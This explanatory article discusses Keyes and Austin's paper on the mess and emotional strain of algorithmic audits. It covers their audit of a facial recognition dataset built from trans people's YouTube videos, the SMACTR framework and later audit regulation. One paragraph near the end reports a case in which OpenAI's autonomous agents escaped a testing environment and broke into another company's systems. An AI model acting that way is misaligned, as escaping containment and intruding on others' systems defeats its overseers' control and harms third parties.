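# Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin on Mess and Emotion in Algorithmic Audits

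## What is an internal audit, and what did Keyes and Austin want to know about it?

*Feeling fixes*, by Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin (2022), is a research paper about algorithmic audits. An algorithmic audit assesses how an algorithmic system, or the data behind it, affects people's rights and interests. By 2022 several groups of researchers had proposed that organisations audit their own systems before releasing them, and Keyes and Austin wanted to know how that would work in practice. To find out, they audited a facial recognition dataset made up of frames from transgender people's YouTube videos, and recorded what the work was like as well as what they found. They called audits as then proposed "toothless" and concluded that the proposals left out much of what decides whether an audit succeeds. Records go missing, data passes between organisations that have no duty to answer an auditor's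 questions, and the work can distress the people who do it.

Keyes was a doctoral student in human-centred design and engineering at the University of Washington and had worked in the technology industry. Austin was a librarian at San Francisco Public Library, where they ran services for people in jail and people leaving it. They also held a doctorate in library and information science, according to a 2022 Library Journal profile. Both are trans, though neither appears in the dataset. Keyes has since become a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, according to Tech Policy Press, and Austin became an assistant professor at Rutgers University in 2026.

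### Internal and external audits

Keyes and Austin took their definition of an algorithmic audit from *The algorithm audit* (2021), in which Brown, Davidovic and Hasan describe it as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on "the rights and interests of stakeholders", meaning anyone the algorithm could affect. But the German Marshall Fund points out in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that "audit" in a law or policy may refer to an organisation's assessment of itself or to a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues still found the whole field "muddled and imprecise".

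Who does the auditing matters most for Keyes and Austin's argument. In an external audit, people outside the organisation examine its system. In a well-known 2018 case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In an internal audit, the organisation building the system examines it, normally before release.

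*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, argues for internal audits by identifying two weaknesses of external ones. First, outsiders can usually only send inputs to a finished model and look at the outputs, because companies guard training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Second, external auditors tend to arrive after launch, when the system has already hurt someone. Employees have access to the data, the design documents and the people who made the decisions, and they can audit a system early enough for the company to change or drop it. Their audits also produce documents that external auditors can use later, so Raji and colleagues present the two kinds of audit as complementary.

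Internal audits are less independent than external ones. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management.

### How SMACTR works

Nine people wrote that 2020 paper, most of whom worked at Google. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. It borrows heavily from aerospace, medicine and finance, industries that have long kept records others can check. Each stage produces documents, which together make up the audit report. Raji and colleagues warn that the process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", but they see this as a strength because AI developers usually work fast.

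They explain the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, which has adopted ethical principles and wants to check its projects against them. One of its clients is Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., which runs photo booths and wants software that triggers the camera when a customer smiles.

In the Scoping stage, the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it might harm, with as little contact with the system as possible. The main document is an ethical review of the intended use, which draws on a social impact assessment. For the photo booth, little seems to be at stake beyond irritated or excluded customers. Raji and colleagues call for the "essential inclusion of independent domain experts and marginalized groups" at this stage. The reasoning is that developers build assumptions into a system without noticing, and people with different experiences can often spot them.

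In the next stage, mapping, the auditors establish who built which part of the system, interview them, and record the result in a stakeholder map. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering tool in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The smile detector now looks less harmless, because it could fail autistic people whose expressions differ from what the software expects, or people from cultures where one doesn't smile for a formal photograph.

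During Artifact Collection, the auditors gather the paperwork that the developers should have produced and tick it off on a checklist. The most important documents are the model card and the datasheet. A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset in a similar way, including how its makers collected it and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of doing so. The auditors learn from the smile detector's model card that somebody might misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. They learn from the datasheet that nearly 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors can write any missing paperwork themselves or require the product team to do so.

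During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail by giving it inputs designed to confuse it. They enter the results in an ethical risk analysis chart, which ranks each possible failure by how likely and how severe it is. In the photo booth example, they find that the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with Company X's principle of fairness. They also find that it handles images of faces, which creates a privacy risk.

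In the Reflection stage, the auditors compare their findings with the principles they started from and agree a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks. Company X might retrain the model on more varied faces, switch the smile trigger off unless a customer opts in, and add a privacy notice. It could then go ahead. Raji and colleagues' other invented client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and they think the audit might well stall or end that project. The auditors keep everything in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone could later reconstruct the key decisions. They then condense it into a summary report.

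Even this toy example involves more than one organisation. Happy-Go-Lucky orders the product, Company X builds it, and the training photographs come from CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity faces that academic researchers compiled. Company X's auditors can read about CelebA, but they have no authority over the people who made it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the origins of large datasets are often hard to trace, but they don't say what an auditor should do when the people who know where the data came from work elsewhere.

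### What Keyes and Austin mean by "mess"

Keyes and Austin call difficulties of this sort "mess", a word they take from the sociologist John Law. In *Making a Mess with Method* (2003), Law tells how a hospital trust asked him and his colleague Vicky Singleton to study its treatment of patients with alcoholic liver disease. They promised to map the "typical trajectories" of patients through the health system, but the consultant who had commissioned the work said he wasn't sure there was such a thing.

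Different staff gave accounts that did not fit together. For example, a local alcohol advice centre saw only people who were sober and had an appointment, but many hospital staff thought patients could just drop in. Interviews that were supposed to be about alcoholic liver disease also drifted to cirrhosis, alcoholism, or quality of life in general. At first Law and Singleton blamed themselves for doing shoddy research. Later they came to think that what they were studying had no single definite form, and that a clear map of it would have been wrong.

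Mess is Law's word for the vague, complex and incoherent parts of a subject that a tidy method leaves out. He worries that researchers who insist on clarity will either miss these parts or describe them falsely. In *After Method* (2004), he says such things get "distorted into clarity". He accepts ordinary methods, and gives the statistical work that linked smoking to lung cancer as an example of their success, but objects to treating them as the only proper way to find things out. In terms that suit Keyes and Austin well, he writes that the world in general is not to be understood through "a methodological version of auditing".

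Keyes and Austin find three kinds of mess in algorithmic audits. The first is that algorithmic systems extend beyond single organisations. SMACTR assumes that one organisation takes a system from idea to deployment, but developers often depend on data and software from third parties.

After data is released, people in other countries or fields may also reuse it for purposes its makers never considered, under different laws and ethical rules. Keyes and Austin think audit designers have paid too little attention to this because they tend to picture a single for-profit company, and so worry about problems such as trade secrets. They argue that responsibility is most likely to be lost when data moves between very different kinds of institution.

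The last kind of mess, and the most important to Keyes and Austin, is what auditors feel. They draw on the scholar Sara Ahmed, who has written about how diversity work in universities can exhaust, hurt or anger the people who do it, or sometimes make them proud. Keyes and Austin say that audit frameworks encourage a wider range of people to take part but include little or nothing about what taking part is like. They think this harms auditors and wastes a source of understanding, because they regard feeling as part of how people come to understand a situation.

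Some of this criticism is a little unfair to Raji and colleagues. Keyes and Austin treat "meticulous and methodical" as a claim about how neatly audits go, but in context it is advice to slow down. Raji and colleagues also say that no audit offers an objective "view from nowhere", and they recommend interviews and fieldwork to cover what numbers leave out. The criticism about emotion is fair, though, since about the closest Raji and colleagues come to discussing it is suggesting that reviewers ask themselves whether they might later have reason to regret a decision.

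Keyes and Austin say that their goal is "not to critique but to complicate". They want the designers of audits to notice how much their plans take for granted, but they don't want anyone to conclude that auditing is pointless. I suspect most designers would still hear "toothless" as criticism, but the paper is an argument about what audit proposals need to add.

### An audit with the difficulties left in

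Keyes and Austin audited the HRT Transgender Dataset, which researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington had assembled from videos of 38 people undergoing hormone replacement therapy (HRT). They chose it partly because it had moved between organisations and contexts, which made it untidy. The case can therefore show that these problems happen, but it is a poor basis for judging how common they are.

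Keyes and Austin used North Carolina's public records law to request correspondence and ethics paperwork from the university. They checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see how the laboratory's description of the dataset had changed. They also wrote to the dataset's creators and to many of its reusers, meaning researchers outside the original team who had obtained a copy.

They also studied themselves. Each kept a journal about every step and difficulty, and they met regularly to compare experiences, sympathise with each other and get past obstacles. This is autoethnography, research in which the researchers' own recorded experience is part of the data. They followed the "feminist holistic reflexivity" of Cheryl Cooky, Jasmine Linabary and Danielle Corple, who had developed it for research on social media. The idea is that researchers should keep examining their own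 role and power in the research while it is going on. Cooky and colleagues did this routinely, through individual journals, shared reflection questions and recorded group discussions.

One possible objection to this design is that a dataset isn't an algorithm. Keyes and Austin reply that algorithms depend on datasets and that most audit proposals include an evaluation of the data, so auditing a dataset is a subset of auditing an algorithm. This seems right. SMACTR includes datasheets, and Brown and colleagues count the way inputs are gathered as part of the algorithm they want audited. But Keyes and Austin's work covers only part of an algorithm audit. It resembles Mapping and Artifact Collection, the stages where auditors reconstruct a history from people and papers. They had no model to test, so their experience is much less relevant to the Testing stage.

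Keyes and Austin's audit was external, as they say, while the proposals they are answering concern internal audits. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published algorithm audits, treated Raji and colleagues' framework separately because auditing a system during development raises different considerations from auditing one already in public use. Keyes and Austin therefore have to reason from what happened to them as outsiders to what would happen to an employee.

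The project's origins may be part of the explanation. Keyes and Austin first presented it, with a different emphasis, at the Association of Internet Researchers conference in October 2020, together with Michael Zimmer of Marquette University. In their abstract, *Autobiography of an Audit*, Keyes, Austin and Zimmer (2020) argued that people assume research at public institutions is more ethical and easier to audit because debates about auditing concentrate on companies and their trade secrets. Their own experience suggested otherwise. The institutional review board (IRB), the committee at a US university that reviews research on human subjects, often has little oversight of research that uses online content, and researchers can be guarded about how they collected and shared their data. Keyes and colleagues had struggled to audit a public university's project, even though such a project ought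 to be well documented "on paper", as they put it.

The abstract contained much of the later paper, including the emotional strain on auditors and the criticism that audit schemes, both external and internal, assume a single organisation to examine. By 2022 the criticism was mainly of internal audits. Zimmer was no longer an author, though Keyes and Austin thank him for his part in the early stages.

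The dates also suggest that the audit probably didn't begin as a test of SMACTR. One of the dataset's makers replied to the auditors' questions on 22 January 2020, five days before the start of the Barcelona conference for which Raji and colleagues wrote their paper. Keyes and Austin seem to have already been in the middle of a frustrating investigation when they found that the framework's description of auditing didn't match it.

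## What did the audit of the HRT Transgender Dataset find?

The dataset began with a YouTube video. Karl Ricanek, who ran a facial recognition laboratory at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, told a reporter that around 2011 a student showed him a time lapse of someone's face changing during hormone replacement therapy. His group liked looking for ways to break the systems it worked on, and he thought no existing software could recognize the first and last faces as the same person, according to The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017). The laboratory collected similar videos of 38 people and cut them into still frames.

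Mahalingam and Ricanek introduced the dataset to other researchers in *Is the eye region more reliable than the face?* (2013). Using the dataset, they found that software recognised people better from the area around the eyes than from the whole face. A follow-up, *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation* (Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert, 2014), reported that an eye-region method beat two commercial whole-face systems by a wide margin.

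Published figures for the dataset's size differ by a factor of about a hundred. Mahalingam and colleagues counted more than 1.2 million images, and Keyes and Austin write of over a million. Kayser-Bril's article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*, gives about 10,000. The laboratory's web page gave an average of 278 images per person, or about 10,600 for 38 people. The smaller figure is probably a count of selected stills and the larger one a count of video frames.

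Ricanek justified the work as border security, saying he was investigating what a terrorist could do after learning that a hormone made it easier to get past facial recognition. In Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years*, he talked about defeating a "billion dollar system" with five dollars' worth of oestrogen pills. Keyes and Austin call this fear "ludicrous" and connect it to an old stereotype of trans people as deceivers.

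The threat does seem far-fetched. The people in the videos had been taking hormones for between several months and three years, so this would be a slow and drastic way to avoid being recognised at an airport. The technical problem is more real, and it could affect a trans traveller whose face no longer matches an old passport photo. But software that better links people to photographs from before their transition could also expose them as trans.

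The people who made the videos wanted to share information about hormone therapy, which was hard to find. In a "transition timeline", someone described their changes over a year or more for others who were considering or going through the same thing. Danielle, a woman whose pictures are in the dataset, told The Verge that such videos had helped her and that she wanted to "pay it forward". She did not hide her identity, but her inclusion still felt to her like a violation of privacy. She added that many trans people are terrified of anything that helps others "spot the trans person".

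### What the laboratory said and what the emails showed

In 2017 the artist and researcher Adam Harvey came across the dataset and posted about it on Twitter, and reporters began asking Ricanek questions. Keyes and Austin later compared his public answers with about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017 that the university had released to them.

| Subject | The laboratory's public account | What Keyes and Austin found |
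|---|---|---|
| Licence | The videos had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse | Every video they could identify had YouTube's standard licence, which then prohibited reuse elsewhere |
| Consent | The team had tried to contact the people in the videos | No record of any such contact, and an email acknowledging that the team lacked written consent |
| Contents | Other researchers received only links to the videos | A Dropbox folder held the full video files |
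| Distribution | It stopped in 2014 | Researchers were still getting access in 2017, and the folder was still online in April 2021 |

The evidence about the contents and the end date is strong, because the auditors could follow the link and see what was there. An exchange from February 2015 is also hard to reconcile with the public account. Gayathri Mahalingam, the postdoctoral researcher on the project, asked Ricanek whether she could send someone cropped images from the dataset. She pointed out that 13 of the videos had gone offline and that the laboratory technically couldn't share the images without permission. Ricanek told her to go ahead, though he didn't want to make a habit of it.

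The evidence about consent is less complete than the table suggests. The laboratory collected the videos in 2011 and 2012, but the university had only fragments of email from before 2014 because it had changed computer systems. Requests for permission could have been sent and later lost. Ricanek told Vice that he had written to everyone he could find contact details for, and that nobody who replied had refused.

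Even by his own account, though, this fell well short of consent. In 2017 he described the messages as a courtesy and said the team might have included people who never answered. Danielle said nobody had contacted her, and Chase Ross, another person in the dataset, told Vice the same. In September 2015 Mahalingam refused to let an outside researcher use the images publicly, saying the laboratory had compiled them without the subjects' "written concern", presumably meaning consent. Her email is evidence against the claim about consent, but it also shows that she was trying to set some limits.

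Keyes and Austin got little help from the people who could have filled the gaps. Mahalingam replied in January 2020 that she had left the university and that they should ask Ricanek. Ricanek forwarded their records request to an administrator and otherwise didn't respond.

The institutional review board had no file on the project because Ricanek had never submitted an application. He says the board told him he didn't need to. The board told Keyes that it hadn't required one because the images came from a public social media website. The university similarly told Vice that federal rules do not treat publicly available data as private information, and that Ricanek may have asked the board for informal advice.

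Keyes and Austin reply that the university requires a formal submission if researchers can identify an individual from the data they obtain. Keyes and Austin identified people themselves, which is a good argument that the board should have looked at the project. But they quote guidance they read in 2021, which doesn't establish what the rules were in 2012. Kayser-Bril therefore goes too far in stating as fact that Ricanek failed to get permission he needed.

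Going without ethics review was also common in the field. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 100 papers that introduced datasets involving human subjects. Only five of those papers mentioned an ethics review.

### Was the folder open to anyone?

In VentureBeat's *How a flawed biometrics research project singled out LGBTQ+ individuals* (2022), Ricanek said that his postdoctoral researcher had set up the Dropbox folder without his knowledge, and that a stranger would have struggled to find it because it had a unique address that nobody had published. He took the folder down after Keyes and Austin alerted him in 2021, and said he was grateful to them. However, he had been copied into emails about the folder years before, so he had a chance to know about it.

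He was less grateful when he spoke to Vice, claiming that the auditors had "actually hacked my Dropbox", which Keyes denied. According to Vice, the records that the university released to the auditors included both the link to the folder and its password. But Keyes and Austin write that in April 2021 the link worked "without any password protection", and Vice's own article also calls the folder unprotected. The folder may have had a password that was later removed, but the published accounts don't settle the question.

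By either account, nobody needed to hack anything, because the university had provided the means of access. Whether there was a password matters more for the people in the videos. Without one, anyone who received a forwarded link could have watched videos that their makers had since deleted or made private.

### Where the copies went

Researchers had to fill in a release agreement to get the dataset, and the university still had the completed forms. Keyes and Austin counted 16 requests from 15 institutions in seven countries. The laboratory had approved every request. Some applicants worked in computer vision, but others were in psychology, marketing or business studies. Their projects ranged from undergraduate coursework to doctoral dissertations. Vice reports that one project involved sending images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label.

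Ricanek told VentureBeat that this was "not a broad use of the data", although he conceded that, from the trans community's point of view, it was probably more than should have happened. He has a point about the number of recipients, since researchers all over the world use MegaFace, a dataset covering roughly 627,000 people that the University of Washington compiled from Flickr photographs. Keyes and Austin were struck instead by how far the videos had spread from the people who understood why they were made.

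The 16 requests are also a minimum. Most of the reusers the auditors contacted didn't answer. Some of those who did said they had never passed the data on, while others couldn't remember. One man told the auditors he couldn't recall sharing the dataset, but he had obtained it as a doctoral student and given it to his own students after becoming a professor at another university.

In another case, a group in Norway had used the dataset although none of its members had requested it. All of them had previously worked with a researcher in India who had requested it. He probably gave them a copy, as Keyes and Austin presume.

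One reuser, who was trans, decided not to use the data because of the same discomfort that had prompted the audit. Kayser-Bril concludes from this that only one of the 16 felt uneasy, but some of them never replied, so we don't know how they felt.

None of the reusers who answered had heard from Ricanek about destroying their copies, or even about the controversy. Machine learning has no agreed procedure for withdrawing a dataset. Longjohn and colleagues observe that dataset makers often withdraw their work without explaining why or telling people to stop using it. They compare six withdrawals and list the HRT Transgender Dataset as one of three that came with no stated reason. Ricanek had given a reason to a journalist, but that was of little use to a researcher in another country who had a copy.

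Recalling the copies of the dataset would not have removed people's "before" and "after" faces from published papers, where computer vision researchers often print sample images. In 2017 a person in the dataset wrote to Ricanek to ask why he was using their pictures without consent. He promised to stop giving out the links and said he would ask about removing the image, but warned that he might not be able to remove it from "bootlegged copies". When Vice checked years later, the paper containing the picture was still online. By then Ricanek had started putting a small yellow box over people's eyes when he reused the images. Keyes and Austin chose not to cite papers that contain the images.

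### Telling the people in the videos

Keyes and Austin then had to decide whether to tell people that they were in the dataset. They rejected what they call an ethic of volunteerism, under which people owe others only the duties they have taken on, because it lets people notice an injustice and do nothing about it. Under that ethic, Keyes and Austin would have owed the subjects nothing, since they hadn't collected the videos.

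Keyes and Austin preferred an ethic of care, which they took from the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. It holds that when someone is in a special position to meet another person's need, that need creates an obligation to help. In an example they borrow from another philosopher, Casey Rebecca Johnson, a swimmer who sees an unknown child drowning nearby ought to help because she is there and can do it without undue risk, even though she never agreed to look after the child. Keyes and Austin had the dataset's documentation and knew that some of the subjects had no idea they were in it, so they concluded that they should tell those people.

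Keyes and Austin had only a list of YouTube links, some nearly ten years old, and expected the search to be difficult or impossible. But using the Wayback Machine, they reconstructed 29 videos, including some that had gone private or offline, and the profiles of the people who had posted them. In 17 cases they also found names, email addresses or other social media accounts. They emailed seven people to introduce themselves, explain the audit and how the dataset had used the recipients' images, and offer to answer questions, but nobody replied.

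Was it right to go looking for them? In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that audits of facial recognition can harm the groups that auditors hope to protect. They had built a test set of 80 celebrities' faces to audit commercial software, and saw that including more people from underrepresented groups also exposed those groups to more risk. Sensitive data can end up being used for purposes unrelated to the audit.

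Keyes and Austin's search carried a risk of this kind. The laboratory's files already contained faces and old links, and the search produced a set of names and contact details for people whose videos showed that they were trans. Some of those people had taken their videos down, perhaps because they no longer wanted anyone to find them. An email about the dataset could also have reached a shared or abandoned account and revealed someone's past to the wrong reader. Keyes and Austin write frankly about how uncomfortable it was to find so much, but don't explain how they stored the information or whether they deleted it.

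Keyes and Austin had consulted the University of Washington's review board about contacting reusers, and the board decided that this wasn't formal research. They don't say whether the board considered the search for the people in the videos. This omission is a little awkward because their paper criticises another university for not reviewing a project that used public data.

*Saving Face* also offers a good argument for contacting the subjects. Raji and colleagues note that a right to opt out is meaningless to people who never find out they are in a dataset. They regarded their celebrities as effectively unreachable. Keyes and Austin could reach at least a few of their subjects, and without a message those people would have had no chance to object. Chase Ross, who learned about the dataset from Vice, was "literally shocked" and thanked the reporter for letting him know.

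On balance the decision seems defensible, mainly because the auditors wrote privately and to only a few people. The seven unanswered emails don't show whether writing to them did any good, since the recipients may have been upset or uninterested, or may never have seen the message.

### Ricanek's defence of the research

Ricanek objects to the common description of his dataset as training data. He told VentureBeat that nobody could build a facial recognition system from 38 people, and that his team had only used the images to evaluate existing algorithms. The laboratory's two papers support him, since both compare how well different methods recognise the faces. *The Verge*'s headline was wrong on this point, and Keyes also spoke of training to VentureBeat. But Ricanek can speak only for his own laboratory's work, and the people in the videos hadn't agreed to their use in testing either.

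He also argues that facial recognition will remain in use, so researchers should help make it work for everyone. He told Vice that as a Black man he understood how technology could become a weapon against minorities, and that "we have to be at the table". In September 2022 he told a US government identity conference that making face-based technology work for trans people would be a policy challenge as well as an algorithmic one, according to Biometric Update's *Prominent facial recognition researcher scraped videos of trans people, left dataset exposed*. Keyes responded by asking how many trans scholars he had involved in his research.

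Ricanek had apologised in 2017 for any pain he had caused. He later recalled a phone call with one of the people in the videos, who told him that having her old images made public was her "biggest nightmare". He said he hadn't thought of that at the time and that he probably wouldn't do the work again. Austin told VentureBeat that the larger issue was how the research happened and how many people it harmed, rather than Ricanek as a person.

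### How people received the paper

Most of the press treated the paper as an exposé of the dataset. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists three press reports under the entry *Facial Recognition Researchers Used YouTube Videos of Transgender People without Consent*. One is from 2017, and the two from 2022 focus on the missing consent and the exposed folder. Vice did the same. Kayser-Bril mentioned, but only in a short paragraph, that Keyes and Austin had wanted to show how messy and emotional audits are.

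In *Fairness Through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) propose letting people correct software that guesses their gender. They had to train their own system on images labelled only male or female, and they cite Keyes and Austin to help explain why more inclusive datasets aren't publicly available: researchers typically take such images from social networks without consent.

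## Why do Keyes and Austin call audits "toothless"?

Keyes and Austin's argument about auditing rests more on what they couldn't find out than on the findings that interested the press. An audit examines past events, so an auditor can only work with what somebody wrote down, kept and is willing to hand over. In Wilmington, much of the early email was gone, and the postdoctoral researcher had left, taking with her any knowledge she had never written down.

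Systems also extend beyond the organisation under audit. Keyes and Austin imagine developers in Canada building an algorithm from a dataset collected by a French university and reformatted by a contractor in Belarus. An auditor might need answers from all three, but the university and the contractor have no duty to reply unless somebody has agreed otherwise. A framework that tells auditors what to do at each stage can't fix this, because other people need to act.

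Keyes and Austin call audits "toothless" because auditors can't make outsiders answer, so they may never learn enough for anyone to be held responsible. This problem arises earlier than the lack of punishment the word usually suggests. Keyes and Austin say explicitly that audits aren't pointless. They want audit proposals to place obligations on "reusers, consumers, intermediaries" as well as on auditors, and to take account of how many institutional processes have to work before an audit can succeed.

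Keyes and Austin don't spell out these obligations. In this case, reusers might have had to record whom they gave copies to, answer an auditor's questions and delete the data on request. A company buying a system might have to check where its data came from, and a labelling contractor might have to keep a record of its changes. They also don't say who could enforce all this across seven countries.

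### SMACTR and the HRT Transgender Dataset

Nobody ran SMACTR on this dataset, and Keyes and Austin don't go through the framework stage by stage, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose the university had appointed its own team to audit the dataset in 2020.

Scoping would have gone fairly well. Raji and colleagues want auditors to start from a project proposal and a statement of principles, and the records office had no notes from the project's early years. But the team could have learned the dataset's purpose from the laboratory's published papers. A trans reviewer could then have explained what it might mean for someone to have their old pictures passed around.

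The problems would have started at the Mapping stage, because SMACTR's stakeholder map records people inside the organisation. It would have listed Ricanek, Mahalingam and their colleagues but left out the 38 people in the videos and everyone who held a copy. A diligent team could have used the release agreements to add the 16 requesters, but not the Norwegian group, which had never filled one in.

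In the Artifact Collection stage, the auditors would have found no ethics file, and could at least have written "no" where the datasheet asks about ethical review. They would have needed a source for everything else. If they had relied on the laboratory's public account, they would have recorded Creative Commons licences and an end to distribution in 2014, both of which were wrong.

Even Raji and colleagues seem to have made a mistake when documenting someone else's data. They filled in their sample datasheet for CelebA from other researchers' studies, and they report that 85.8% of the people in the dataset are darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. They probably swapped the two figures, because that split is hard to believe for a collection of celebrity photographs.

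The team had no model to attack in the Testing stage, but it could have tested the data by trying to identify people. Keyes and Austin did roughly this when they traced the video makers. Their success would have put identification near the top of the risk chart.

In the Reflection stage, the team could have agreed with Ricanek that he would close the Dropbox folder and ask the 16 requesters to delete their copies. After that, the plan would have depended on the goodwill of people the university didn't employ.

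### Would an audit before release have worked?

The exercise is unfair to SMACTR in one important way, because Raji and colleagues designed the framework for use before release. If the audit had happened in 2012, the people who collected the videos would probably still have been there to explain what they had done. The auditors would have produced documents during the project, and might have been able to make the team supply any that were missing. They could have checked the licences by opening the videos on YouTube and reading the label. If they had asked about consent, they would have learned that the team had none in writing. Since nobody outside had a copy of the dataset yet, the university could have prevented most of the later harm by refusing to release it.

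Keyes and Austin don't really answer the best objection to their "toothless" argument, which is that many of their difficulties came from arriving years late and from outside. Ricanek could ignore two strangers more easily than he could have ignored his own university's auditors.

Keyes and Austin argue that companies are likely to keep worse records than universities. They point out that even a large public university with established procedures had lost material, and that private firms lack those traditions and vary greatly in size and stability. This is plausible for a start-up that might close next year. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that documents in AI projects may be scattered across teams or missing. But a large company could easily keep better records than a university laboratory, and Keyes and Austin offer no evidence comparing the two. The comparison is more convincing for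 external auditors, who can't use a public records law to get a private company's emails.

An audit in 2012 might also not have stopped the project for other reasons. Auditors using SMACTR measure a system against the organisation's own principles. This university's review board saw no need to examine research on public videos, and the university's auditors might have taken the same view. Raji and colleagues also leave open how an organisation should choose which systems to audit, and a small academic dataset would have been an unlikely choice.

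The argument is strongest on reuse of the data after release. A careful audit could have led to a better release agreement, one that banned recipients from passing on copies and required them to delete the data if asked. But to enforce these terms, the university would have needed someone to keep in touch with the recipients for years, and some way to make a professor in another country comply.

Companies that use other people's data have the same problem in reverse. Raji and colleagues note that internal auditors in finance usually have access to outsourced operations, and an AI company could write similar rights into its contract with a paid supplier. The company has much less power over a laboratory whose dataset it downloaded for free.

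Later researchers have studied auditing across organisations. *Data Patching* (2026) examines how audits of individual institutions fail in public services that involve several of them, and cites newer work on auditing the pathways between institutions. A system can also change after an audit while staying within the same organisation. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that a methodologically sound audit can become inaccurate when the provider changes the model.

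### Do audits lead to accountability?

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, as well as audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that only some audits had led to consequences, and that journalists' audits had the most impact. The timing of an audit and whether the auditor was internal or external mattered less than factors such as the choice of target and how the auditors communicated their findings. This weakens the case that early, internal audits would solve the problem. The review supports Keyes and Austin only indirectly, though, because Birhane and colleagues examined what happened after audits, not whether other organisations had answered the auditors' questions.

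Some external audits have led to changes without any legal power. According to Birhane and colleagues, the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used image dataset, withdrew it after an audit, and Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrity faces after a Financial Times investigation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds the case of the Dutch student grants agency, where external audits led to recourse for people affected by its algorithm. Even the audit of the HRT Transgender Dataset had some effect, since Ricanek took down the Dropbox folder after the auditors alerted him to it, according to VentureBeat. "Toothless" would be wrong if it meant that audits never achieve anything, but makers who withdraw a dataset under public pressure may still have no control over the copies.

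Organisations can also limit what an audit covers. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) cites Keyes and Austin on the "messy boundaries" of algorithmic systems. It examines four attempts at auditing, none of which settled the dispute that had prompted it. It also describes how HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an auditor but kept its controversial facial analysis out of the audit. The company behind ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunshots, resisted a full audit.

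One response is to give auditors more access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that external auditors should be able to examine a model's inner workings, code, training data and documentation. With the documentation and data, an auditor can trace a fault to a decision the developers made. They also warn that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. Their proposal would help an auditor facing a secretive company, but it can't recover records that no longer exist.

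Auditors sometimes need more data and computing power rather than deeper access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, how many queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. More data and computing power helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, while seeing inside the model was decisive in catching a developer who reported false outputs.

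Goyal and colleagues also describe a recent case in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. These investigators got much more cooperation than Keyes and Austin did, but OpenAI still largely set the terms.

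New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that few employers had published the required summaries and that the methods behind them varied widely. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

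Even an employer that obeys the law may not learn much from its audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) draws on other studies of the law to explain how an audit can meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) adds that the law leaves remedies to other mechanisms. New York's experience suggests that the duties Keyes and Austin want for reusers and suppliers would achieve little without clear standards and someone willing to enforce them.

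### Does the law bind anyone besides the auditor?

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year. The reports go to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) explains that approved researchers also have a right to request data from the platforms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, which suit systems that change slowly. The Act's duties apply to the platforms, and don't cover a laboratory that downloads videos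 from YouTube or the people it shares them with.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to what Keyes and Austin asked for. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, although most suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt. These duties aren't in force yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it probably would not have covered most of the academics who obtained the HRT Transgender Dataset.

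## What does auditing do to the auditor, and can emotion improve an audit?

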